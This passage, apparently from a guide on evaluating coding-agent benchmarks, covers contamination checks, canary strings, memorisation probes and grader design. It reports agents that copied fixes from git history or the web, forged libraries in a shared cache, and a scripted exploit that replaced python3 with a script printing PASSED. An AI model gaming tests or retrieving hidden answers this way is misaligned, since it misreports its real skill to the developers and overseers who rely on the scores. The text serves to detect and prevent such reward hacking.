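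Another way to keep solutions out of training data is to write tasks that have never had a public solution. Datacurve did this for its DeepSWE benchmark, which is separate from the DeepSWE agent that Together AI trained in 2025. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 113 tasks set in 91 active open-source repositories. Its authors wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. Datacurve's dataset page lists the languages as TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. Each task has a hand-written program that checks observable behaviour, so a solution need not resemble the author's. The benchmark therefore has new instances, new authors and a new grader, although the surrounding code is public and an agent may know it well. Stanford's AIMS Lab does not class the benchmark as saturated, and *Agentic Tests Beyond the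 Bug Hunt* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-Bench Pro with it in its coding index.

Each Terminal-Bench task puts the agent in a container with a command line and requires a result such as a database snapshot, a formal proof, a trained model or a CAD file, rather than a repository patch. The benchmark began in May 2025 with 80 handmade tasks, and version 2.0 followed in November with 89. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 harder tasks in seven domains. Before accepting a task, reviewers run a strong agent on it, check that a known solution passes, and have another agent look for ways to cheat. Version 4.0 dropped eight of these tasks, two because the newest models always solved them and two because solutions had become public. The current version has 66 tasks, according to *Agentic Coding* by the data company Snorkel AI. By the company's figures, the best agent in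 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, solved 58.2% of them.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on multi-hour builds. It has 20 projects that would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, and it allows the agent 2 to 10. One project is to write a C compiler in Rust that must agree with gcc, the standard compiler, on 896 tests. Others are to clone Slack or to fine-tune a small language model. Most tasks come with some visible tests that the agent can use as it works, but stricter hidden checks decide the score. For some of the product clones, a second agent also operates the finished application through its interface, and the score is the lower of the two results. In June 2026, no system solved as many as 30% of the attempts.

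*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can rebuild a program without its source code. It uses 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to FFmpeg and SQLite. The agent gets the documentation and a compiled executable, which it can run but not read. It must write a program that behaves the same way, in any language and without internet access. Another agent built the hidden tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording its outputs, which produced a median of 770 tests per program. In May 2026, none of nine models passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs.

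ProgramBench's task type and grader are both very far from bug fixing. But the original source code is public, so a model may remember parts of it. Yang and colleagues also point out that their pipeline could produce training data. Once a developer trains an agent on such data, ProgramBench becomes a near benchmark for that agent.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Highest score | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
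| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 95.5% (Mythos 5) | June 2026 | R&D World |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, public | 642 | 99.4% (Claude Opus 5) | October 2026 | Dan and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro, commercial | 276 | 17.8% (Claude Opus 4.1) | September 2025 | Deng and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 58.2% (GPT-6 Astra) | September 2026 | Snorkel AI |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | under 30% | June 2026 | Desai and colleagues |
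| ProgramBench | 200 | 0% fully rebuilt | May 2026 | Yang and colleagues |

The low scores in the older rows come from older models and do not show the limits of current ones. The top score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 rose from 34.4% at release to 42.7% by September 2026.

### Secrecy, freshness and size

A private test set is harder to leak but also harder to check. Dan and colleagues could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks because they could read the tasks. The held-out set mirrors the public one, so it may well have similar faults, but nobody outside Scale AI can check. Outsiders also need the owner to run the evaluation, or at least permit it. When the model runs on its provider's servers, each evaluation sends the private tasks to that provider, so keeping them secret depends on what the provider does with the data.

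Private sets also tend to be small when the code is expensive to obtain. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents tasks from production codebases that the company licensed from other firms, in areas such as billing and tax. The best system, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. There are only ten tasks, so each accounts for ten points of the score. Running each task many times gives a better estimate of performance on those ten, but little information about performance on other tasks. SWE-Marathon has the same problem to a lesser degree, since each of its tasks accounts for five points.

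Fresh task sets vary in difficulty from month to month. Golubev and colleagues tested several other models on the same two SWE-rebench sets. Between May and June, gpt-oss-120b dropped from 24.8% to 19.5% and Llama-4 Maverick from 19.0% to 13.7%, although neither model had changed. Someone comparing one agent's May score with another's June score could mistake a five-point drop caused by harder tasks for a difference in skill. The published percentages are consistent with sets of about 40 tasks each, where one task is worth 2.5 points, so swings of this size are unsurprising. The remedy is to test the agent on the same tasks before and after training, and to pool several months if enough fall after the cut-off date.

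New versions of a benchmark cause larger changes in scores. Fable 5 scored 83.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 33.8% on 3.0, so a score means little without its version number. To keep such changes visible, Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions the way software projects do. A change in the first number requires new runs, for example because the tasks or time limits changed. A change in the second requires only regrading the saved output, and a change in the third leaves old scores valid.

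A developer with enough budget can combine a public benchmark that others can audit, a fresh one whose tasks postdate the training data, and a private one for occasional checks. If it can afford only one outside benchmark, newly written tasks with their own graders probably give the most independence for the price, provided the model can solve some of them before the training.

### Settling the choice in advance

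This care is wasted if the developer picks the benchmark after seeing the results. Suppose training did not change an agent's general skill, and the measured change on each benchmark is noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected gain on one benchmark chosen in advance is zero. If the developer runs six benchmarks with independent noise and reports the best result, the expected gain is about 2.5 points. If each benchmark has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" gain by luck, the chance that at least one of the six does so is $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%.

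Selective reporting can also make a real gain look broader than it is. Zhang and colleagues' model, trained on the original SWE-Gym tasks, improved on SWE-bench Verified but not on SWE-Bench Pro. A reader who saw only the first result could easily assume that the gain extends beyond Python tasks similar to those used in training.

The choice of benchmark has to be final before training ends, and preferably before it starts. If the developer consults a benchmark during training, for instance to change the mix of training tasks, it becomes a development set. Golubev and colleagues used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to monitor training, then reported a final score on the whole benchmark. Those 50 tasks are a tenth of the benchmark, so any distortion is probably small, but reporting a score on only the other 450 would have avoided it.

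The plan can be short, but it should name each benchmark and its version, list any tasks to leave out, label each benchmark as near, middle or far, and fix the harness, the number of attempts and the main score. If a benchmark turns out to be broken partway through the evaluation, the developer can drop it but should disclose this and still report the result. The developer should also disclose any benchmark added later and report its result. The final report should list every benchmark that anyone ran on the trained agent, including those where nothing improved.

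Current practice is much looser. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examines the scores published with a week of major model releases in September 2026. Taken at face value, the scores made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1. Marie doubts that ranking and complains that companies publish such scores with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools or sampling they used.

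## Checking for leaks into the training or the run

Even a carefully chosen benchmark gives a misleading score if the agent has access to the answers. Most repository tasks come from public projects, so a model's pretraining data probably contains the fixed code, and perhaps also the pull request and release notes that describe it. Fine-tuning can expose the model to the same tasks again if the developer's own training tasks overlap with the benchmark. A model can also learn answers indirectly, when its developer trains it on attempts recorded from a stronger model, called the teacher. If the teacher memorised a fix, its attempts may contain that fix. An agent may also find the fix during the run, in the repository's version history or on the web.

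These routes need separate checks. Deleting the version history doesn't stop a model from reproducing a fix it memorised in pretraining, and a model that has never seen a task can still copy the answer from GitHub while working on it.

### Searching the training data

Developers can search their own fine-tuning data directly. Comparing repository names takes the least work, but it misses copies of a project under another name. Commit identifiers identify an exact change, but a fix gets a new identifier when somebody copies it to another branch. Text matching catches such copies if it covers both the issue and the lines that the gold patch adds. It can still miss paraphrases, such as an issue rewritten by a language model.

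If the training data includes recorded attempts by a teacher model, the developer should run the same search over the teacher's output. The developer should also use the later of the two models' data cut-off dates, or the teacher's release date if its maker does not publish a cut-off. For example, suppose a model's pretraining data ends in December 2025, but its teacher's data runs to June 2026. Tasks from April 2026 look new, but their solutions may have been in the teacher's data and reached the model through the teacher's output, perhaps in a form that text matching misses.

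Pretraining data is harder to search because it is enormous and, for commercial models, secret. The audit tool *AgentSeal* instead searches public code sources for SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, gold patches and tests. A match shows that a model could have trained on the material, but not that it did or that it memorised anything.

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) infers exposure from a model's answers and the project's public history. It picks snippets that recur within a repository but contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. The model gets the code up to that word and has to supply it. If the model succeeds much more often than it would on an unfamiliar repository, the repository was probably in its training data. *BenchChecker* then checks whether the last version of the repository before the model's cut-off contains the fix. On three open models with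 known training data, the method scored around 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

For most of the leading systems examined, the method counted only 174 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified as unexposed. Some of those may have leaked too, because the method counts a task as unexposed if the project's developers rewrote the fixed code before the cut-off, even though the original pull request is still online.

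Comparing an agent's patch with the gold patch is simpler but less reliable. As Wu and colleagues point out, a model can write a similar patch from the issue alone, or remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes refactoring and test writing, reports similarity scores of only 0.08 to 0.16 between the gold patches and two models' passing refactoring solutions. Scores that low make word-for-word copying unlikely but do not rule out contamination.

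### Canary strings

A canary string is distinctive marker text, often a long random identifier, that a benchmark's authors put in its files. Developers can then remove every document that contains it from their training data. OpenAI recommends strict filtering by canary strings, along with password protection for published datasets.

A canary string keeps a file out of training only if the file contains the string and developers filter for it. Django's repository and release notes contain many SWE-bench solutions but no canary. The string is also lost when somebody copies a task without it, or when a teacher model writes out a solution from memory. If a model can recite a canary, it has almost certainly trained on marked files, but it may have trained on unmarked copies even if it can't.

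Canaries can help an agent find answers during a run, because a unique string is easy to search for. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* tells its automatic reviewer to watch for agents that look up a task by its canary.

### Probing for recall

Another approach is to ask a model what it remembers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the best-known attempt. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The same report found that many of the benchmark's hardest tasks have defective tests. In one Django task, the hidden tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had "maybe added" it "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did introduce the parameter in version 4.1, and its release notes describe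 the change.

Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, so a leak on this scale could inflate a score by as much as half a year of apparent progress. However, some of the 31 passes may have been lucky guesses.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns per task, it could change its questions, the system prompt and the opening words of the other model's answer based on what it had learned so far. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new task-specific information had appeared and rated the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong". For each case rated "strong", another judge model checked that GPT-5 had not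 revealed too much to the model it was questioning. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced some solutions or task details, but the published examples are not equally convincing:

- Gemini received only the identifier of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break. It produced a close version of the task's summary and the gold patch, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers.
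- GPT-5.2 received the identifier and part of the title of a task about Django's login code. It reproduced the new condition, `if username is None or password is None`, but put it too early in the function. In that position, it would reject users who log in with an email address in place of a username.
- Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix had deleted those lines, so they were part of the old code that every agent gets with the task. The quotation shows that Claude had memorised Astropy's source code, but it is weaker evidence that Claude had seen the fix.

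OpenAI's probe shows that all three models had been trained on some of the benchmark, but not how much, because OpenAI did not publish a count of contaminated tasks. The probe also can't rank the models by contamination, since they differ in capability and may differ in how readily they respond to this kind of questioning. When the probe finds nothing, the model may still have memorized the answer and use it once given the code. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation because of faulty tasks.

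In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each task description to a model piece by piece, and human experts judged whether its answers contained details it had not yet been given. Every model they tested showed signs of recall on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified, and produced concrete patch or test content on more than 18%. The 18% figure is the better guide to memorised answers, because the 65% figure includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which anyone who knows Django well could sometimes do from the description.

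Probes can also test newly written material. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking hardware designs, masked 120 passages in its expert-written specifications and asked four models to fill them in. The models recovered little, but each had only one guess per passage, so this is a weaker test than 15 turns of adaptive questioning.

### Answers found during the run

NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the real situation the test imitates. A programmer fixing a new bug can't look up the fix because nobody has written it yet. But benchmarks often use old bugs, and many task containers shipped with the project's full version history, including the commit that fixed the bug. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), Datacurve found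 that two Claude models had read the fix from this history in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs it reviewed.

The web can be an even larger source of answers. Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models, had an AI auditor read 731 SWE-Bench Pro transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 Max without seeing which attempts had passed. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and in the version history in 9%. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix. When Cursor deleted the history and restricted network access, scores fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for Opus 4.8 Max and from 74.7% to 54.0% for Cursor's own Composer 2.5, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Agents also looked for answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

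Reinforcement learning can make this worse. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a training run at the AI company Poolside whose SWE-Bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump, and found that the agent was taking solutions from the version history. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that its models copied existing solutions in training environments and on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench. An agent rewarded in training for looking up the existing fix can do the same on any held-out benchmark with the same leak, and the developer may mistake the gain for transfer.

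To prevent this, the developer should replace the version history with a single commit of the starting code. Deleting other branches is not enough, because tags may still point to the fix. *Maco-RL* also had to remove build files and installed copies of the project that contained the missing code. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) patched its own copies of SWE-Bench Pro but warns that the official container images may still be vulnerable. Before the evaluation, it is worth searching each finished container for the lines the gold patch adds.

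Network access is harder to block because some tasks need it. Cursor allowed connections only to package registries, the services that programs download libraries from. But registries also host other releases of the project under test, and later ones may contain the fix. Adams and colleagues saw an agent try to download an older release of Astropy to read the original version of a function. Dan and colleagues allow a connection only to the model, which is safer but rules out tasks that need online resources. A compromise is to let the agent install packages but block the project's own package and copies of it.

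Telling the agent not to look for existing solutions also helps. In early tests at Poolside, this reduced such searches but did not eliminate them. The instruction also makes the rule explicit, so the developer can fairly penalise an agent that breaks it.

### Reading the transcripts

Whatever precautions the developer takes, somebody should check the transcripts for retrieved answers. A small sample is not enough, because if 2% of attempts contain a retrieved answer, a reviewer of 30 transcripts has a 55% chance of seeing none. NIST recommends AI-based review for this reason. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on a small coding agent, uses simple rules to flag suspicious transcripts, then a language model to discard the false alarms, which make up most of the flags. This takes little compute, but it misses any retrieved answer that the rules do not flag.

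The reviewer also needs rules for what an agent may do. Artificial Analysis permits agents on Terminal-Bench to install packages and read documentation. An agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then works it out itself can still pass. But an agent that obtains the reference solution or expected output from outside scores zero, even if it rewrites the answer in its own words. On FrontierCode, which uses changes to real projects, an agent also scores zero if it looks up the original pull request.

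Good evidence that an agent retrieved its answer connects a source to the submitted work. In a case from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an agent fetched the project's own version of the test file it had to write, asked for the "verbatim" text, and submitted work with matching details. A connection to GitHub alone would be much weaker evidence, since the agent might have been reading about a library the project uses.

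Memorised answers are rarely visible in transcripts. An agent that remembers a fix can open the right file and enter the fix, leaving the same transcript as an agent that worked it out quickly. The `edit_only` case was discovered only because GPT-5.2's reasoning contained a reference to the parameter's history.

### How much the answers raise a score

The developer can measure the effect of answers found during a run by closing the leak and running the agent again. The effect is often smaller than the number of passes with found answers suggests. If Cursor had counted every pass with a retrieved answer as a failure, Opus 4.8 Max would have scored about 32%. With the leaks closed, it scored 73.0%, so it could solve most of those tasks without the answer. Dan and colleagues report a similar result for a frontier model that had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub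 blocked, it still passed 237 of them. Rerunning the agent therefore gives a better estimate of its skill than scoring retrieved answers as zero, though the zero may be a fair penalty.

Memorised answers are harder to remove, so researchers compare tasks that a model may have seen with tasks that it probably has not. When Wu and colleagues removed the exposed tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 2023 model's score fell by 42.5% of its original value, but a 2025 model's fell by only 5.2%. For the ten best submissions, the fall exceeded 20% on tasks that take a person one to four hours. But only about 25 such tasks remained, so a single task changes the score by four points. The exposed tasks may also have been easier, since fixes that survive unchanged for years may tend to be simple.

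Exposure does not guarantee success either. Wu and colleagues found 30 exposed tasks that all ten of the best submissions failed. In 16 of them, the agents had edited the wrong part of the code, so even a memorised patch would have been little help.

Comparing tasks from before and after a model's training cut-off has a similar weakness. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave two older Claude models only the text of an issue and asked which files the fix had changed. The models named every file for 63% to 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks but only 8% to 19% of tasks in two newer SWE-rebench sets. Memorisation could explain this gap, but so could newer fixes involving more files, which would make it harder to name them all. When the models also got a list of the project's files and had to name just one correct file, Claude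 3.5 scored slightly higher on the January 2025 SWE-rebench tasks (87%) than on SWE-bench Verified (84%).

A reference model that is older than both sets of tasks can help separate the effect of memorisation from that of difficulty. Suppose an agent scores 60% on old tasks and 45% on new ones, while the reference model scores 40% and 30%. The reference model can't have memorised either set, so its ten-point drop must come from difficulty. If difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, exposure might explain the other five points of the agent's drop. But both models lost a quarter of their original score, so there is no excess drop to attribute to exposure if difficulty lowers scores proportionally. We can't tell from these scores which assumption is right.

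Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the task and changing its appearance. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote some code without changing what it does. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A model that relies on recognising the project should then score lower.

| Model | Tasks | Original (%) | Disguised (%) |
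|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak | 56.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 110 SWE-rebench tasks newer than the model | 17.3 | 17.3 |

Renaming had the largest effect of any single change, while rewording the issue had almost none. The last row is meant to check that the disguise does not make tasks harder in general, but it is weak support because the model solved only 19 of the 110 tasks. A drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks, which chance could hide. Besides blocking memorised answers, renaming removes the advantage of knowing Django well, which a human Django developer would also have. The drops of 6 to 14 points therefore measure the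 value of all familiarity with these projects, not only of having seen the fixes.

For a developer who wants to know whether training worked, the level of contamination matters less than whether training changed its effect. The model has the same pretraining data before and after training, so prior exposure cancels out if the model uses it equally well both times. But training on many tasks like the pandas one with the undisclosed warning text could teach the model to rely more on its memory. The developer can test for this by running both versions on original and disguised tasks. If the gain is much smaller on the disguised tasks, some of the gain on the originals probably came from better use of what the model already knew about those projects.

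## Designing and checking the grader

A grader can give the wrong score even to an agent that did all its own work. Project developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to confirm one fix, not to judge every possible one. Anyone who needs a more reliable grader can build one or test an existing one before trusting it. Either way, the grader should not share its scripts or judge model with the training environment.

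### From requirements to hidden checks

Designing a grader starts with the task description, because a check is fair only if the description or the surrounding code specifies what the check requires. In one task from pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, the issue reports that pyreverse, pylint's program for drawing class diagrams, ignores type hints. The user shows a class with the argument `a: str = None` and asks for "something like" `a : String` in the diagram. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, although neither the issue nor the existing code specifies that name. OpenAI points out that a correct fix without a function of that name fails with an import error.

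A better grader for this task would begin with a written requirement that pyreverse show the type given in a type hint, in a stated format. The requirement has to state the format because the phrase "something like" leaves it open. The grader would then run pyreverse on the user's class and check that the type appears in the output. A fix can pass this check whatever its functions are called.

A benchmark's test inputs may be secret, but *Relic* (2026) argues that its requirements should not be. If the task description says that a program must read JSON and CSV files, it is fair to test the program on an unfamiliar JSON file but not on a YAML file.

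Descriptions can also reveal too much. The engineers who revised SWE-Bench Pro for Dan and colleagues had to state every behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, without revealing how the patch implements it. In one description, they replaced an instruction to update a particular `try-catch` block in a particular function with the error that the application should raise.

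Names are harder to handle because tests must call the agent's code by name. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) compares rules for which names to disclose. Its own rule discloses only the names through which the tests and the implementation interact. That averages 1.2 names per SWE-Bench Pro task, compared with 17.2 in the benchmark's original descriptions. Disclosing more names can raise scores, but a name can help the agent without being necessary for the tests.

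Ideally, whoever writes the checks should work from the requirements without seeing the gold patch, so that the checks don't depend on the patch's accidental details. In *TestJack* (2026), an agent strengthens a task's tests using only the description, the repository and the existing tests. The new tests then run on a valid solution in a separate container. If they fail, the agent gets an error report with the solution's details removed.

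The finished checks and any sample data they use have to stay out of the agent's container. This is easy to get wrong. Leaked test files were one reason Dan and colleagues had to repair 40 of SWE-Bench Pro's container images.

### Running the checks in a clean copy

SWE-Bench Pro's original harness ran the tests in the container that the agent had just used. It restored the test files but not the programs that run them. To show the danger, Dan and colleagues wrote a scripted agent that got full marks by leaving the source code alone and replacing `python3` with a script that prints "PASSED". Some real agents that could not download a library forged a version of it in a shared cache, where it did not appear in their patch.

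To prevent this, the harness can save the agent's changes as a patch, apply the patch to a fresh copy of the container, and run the tests there. Applying the patch also copies over any forgery it contains, so Dan and colleagues search patches for signs of forgery, such as a large new directory that imitates a third-party library.

Grading in the agent's container also denied some agents credit for correct work. In 44 runs, the agent had edited a file that the hidden tests also change. The tests then failed to install, and the harness recorded a failure. The revised harness restores such files before it installs the tests, and none of these failures recurred.

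### Trying the grader on known answers

The usual first check, that the gold patch passes and an empty one fails, succeeds on all 642 tasks in the revised SWE-Bench Pro. It takes little effort and is worth repeating on the machines that will run the evaluation. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for generating graders, reports that in its setup of Terminal-Bench 4.0, the reference solution failed its own tests on 22 of the 66 tasks and produced no verdict on 10 more. The paper attributes this to its own setup, not to the benchmark, but any agent scored on that setup would have faced at least 22 tasks that the reference solution could not pass. *Veritas* also ran each check several times, which exposed two SymPy tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose verdicts changed from one run to the next.

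Even a weak grader can reject an empty patch, so the grader also needs to be tested on plausible wrong solutions. *Veritas* altered Terminal-Bench's reference solutions to create 133 candidates. The official tests rejected 89 and accepted 44. Of those 44, 15 had the same effect as the reference solution, and the tests probably should have rejected the other 29. *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark for building and changing websites, admits a task only if its reference solution passes and a carefully designed wrong one fails. All 479 pairs meet this condition, but this does not measure how often the grader judges agents' work correctly, because people who already knew what the grader would check wrote the wrong solutions.

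Correct alternatives take more work because someone has to write them. When an engineer edited a task description for Dan and colleagues, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, solved the task from the new text. The edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

Strong agents are an easier source of alternative solutions. Dan and colleagues ran four combinations of model and harness on every task and had a language model check the failures for patches that fit a reasonable reading of the description. This flagged 39 tasks that an audit of the descriptions, tests and gold patches had missed. One came from vuls, a security scanner. When an application's name is unreadable, the hidden test requires the scanner to use the folder name without its extension, so `Sample.app` becomes `Sample`. The description did not mention dropping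 the extension, and every earlier configuration failed. Once the description included this, all five systems shown for the task solved it.

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) keeps test results from deciding whether an alternative solution is correct. An agent solves the task without access to the tests, and a reviewer then judges the solution on the evidence. If the test results contradict that judgement, the reviewer must repair the tests and leave the solution and the judgement unchanged.

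### Tests, end states, rubrics and reviewers

Hidden tests work well for tasks with a definite interface, such as a function or a command. They are easy to rerun and usually give the same result each time, but they check only the cases their author thought of.

Another kind of grader checks the end state the agent leaves behind. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) explains that τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, compares the final database with the one that a reference series of actions would produce and searches the agent's reply for certain strings. An agent can therefore pass by any route that leads to the right result, including a forbidden one. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a study of the benchmark's airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the actions that changed the database violated policy, even where the final database was right. Similarly,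 a coding agent could disable a server's access controls while repairing it, then restore them at the end. For some rules, the grader therefore needs to check the transcript as well as the end state.

A rubric lists grading criteria and gives each a weight. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) grades solutions to newly written tasks using rubrics from the task writers instead of a project's existing tests. Rubrics can cover qualities that tests miss, such as readable code, but a person or a model has to judge them.

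FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, combines these methods to judge whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each of 150 tasks. Conventional tests check behaviour. The agent's own new tests must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the problem. Other rules limit which files the agent may change and how much, and a language model reviews the quality of the code. Maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, and a patch that fails any of these scores zero. Other patches get a weighted sum of the criteria they meet.

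FrontierCode also has a way to avoid the `get_annotation` problem. On complex tasks, a language model can adapt the tests to the names and wording in the agent's solution before they run. The names then don't have to be disclosed, but the model could adapt a test until it no longer catches a real fault.

One of its tasks, in a C++ project, asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING` and asks that every warning use it. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line through the new function and the rest through the old output stream. This prints the same text as the preferred solution, so a test of the output could not tell them apart. The maintainer still made it a blocker, because a later change to `LOG_WARNING` could send the first line somewhere different from the rest.

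By the standard of *Relic*, this is close to an unstated requirement, because the description doesn't mention multi-line warnings. Lu and colleagues want agents to infer such things, as a human contributor would have to. That is reasonable to measure, but a patch can then work perfectly and still score zero. Developers who use a benchmark like this should report correctness separately, or readers may mistake poor style for code that doesn't work.

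Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds projects and new kinds of work, including security patches and performance improvements. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those of version 1.1, and its criteria are stricter. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on 2.0.

Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but they say in one place that this figure covers only false positives and in another that it covers all misclassifications. Outsiders cannot easily check the figure because the tasks are private.

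Any grader that relies on judgement needs to be tested. FrontierCode writes four solutions to each task, intended to score across the whole range from 0 to 100%, and checks whether the rubric separates them. For *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark for finding and fixing bugs, four people reviewed a sample of 50 tasks to see whether every reasonable fix would pass the hidden tests. A majority approved each task, and all four approved 47 of them.

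### What the audits found

In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a second team verified the faults they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 49, the tests were too narrow and demanded particular implementation details, as in the pylint task. In 26, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that was not in the description. The other seven had assorted problems.

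A SymPy task shows what "too wide" means. The function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form $x^n = a \pmod p$, and the reported issue is that it misses the root $x = 0$ when $p$ divides $a$. The developers' pull request fixed this and two other issues. The hidden tests cover all three fixes, although the benchmark's description covers only the missing root. In OpenAI's runs, models often failed even though they had made the requested fix.

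A test can contradict the task description. *SWE-Proof* (2026) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user complains about the first threshold that a function returns and proposes capping thresholds at 1. The hidden test requires the first threshold to be infinity, so an agent that follows the user's suggestion fails.

The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 96 tasks unsolved. If nobody could pass a faulty task, the highest possible score would have been 83.6%, 2.7 points above the record. But the faults did not make every task impossible, since GPT-5.2 had solved 31 that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, perhaps with the help of recalled details. Faulty tasks could therefore account for most of the remaining gap, but this calculation does not show that they did.

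The 59.4% also cannot be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and tests that reject correct work are concentrated in those tasks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the same point and calls for a representative sample to estimate how common the faults are. If OpenAI's verdicts are right, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty, since the audit did not cover the other 362. Some of those could also have tests that accept wrong patches, which would make the tasks look easy.

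OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks began with an automatic filter, which flagged 286. In one review of the flagged tasks, software agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were found to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. In one broken task, the description shows a table-of-contents line that begins with one space, but the hidden test requires two.

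The best pass rate had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which suggests that agents were passing some of the broken tasks. At 80.3%, an agent fails 144 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, or 219, the agent must have passed at least 75 of them (34%), even if all its failures were on broken tasks. The minimum is 56 with the lower estimate of 200 broken tasks, and 105 with the higher estimate of 249.

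Loose tests, which check too little, explain some of these passes. The engineers considered them the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the agent passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault. Some of these may also have had loose tests, because the engineers often found several faults in one task. In others, the agent may have guessed the missing detail from the surrounding code, recalled it from training, or found the original fix during the run.

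*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) looked for overly strict tests in both benchmarks, including the tasks that OpenAI did not review. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read the description and the fail-to-pass tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as overspecified only if both models answered no. On 206 tasks known to be either overspecified or sound, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

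| Benchmark | Auditor | Method | Faulty tasks | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | engineers, on 138 hard tasks | 82 | at least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aggarwal and Hu | two models, on all tasks | 117 | 23% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public | OpenAI | agents and a researcher, on 286 flagged tasks | 200 | 27.4% |
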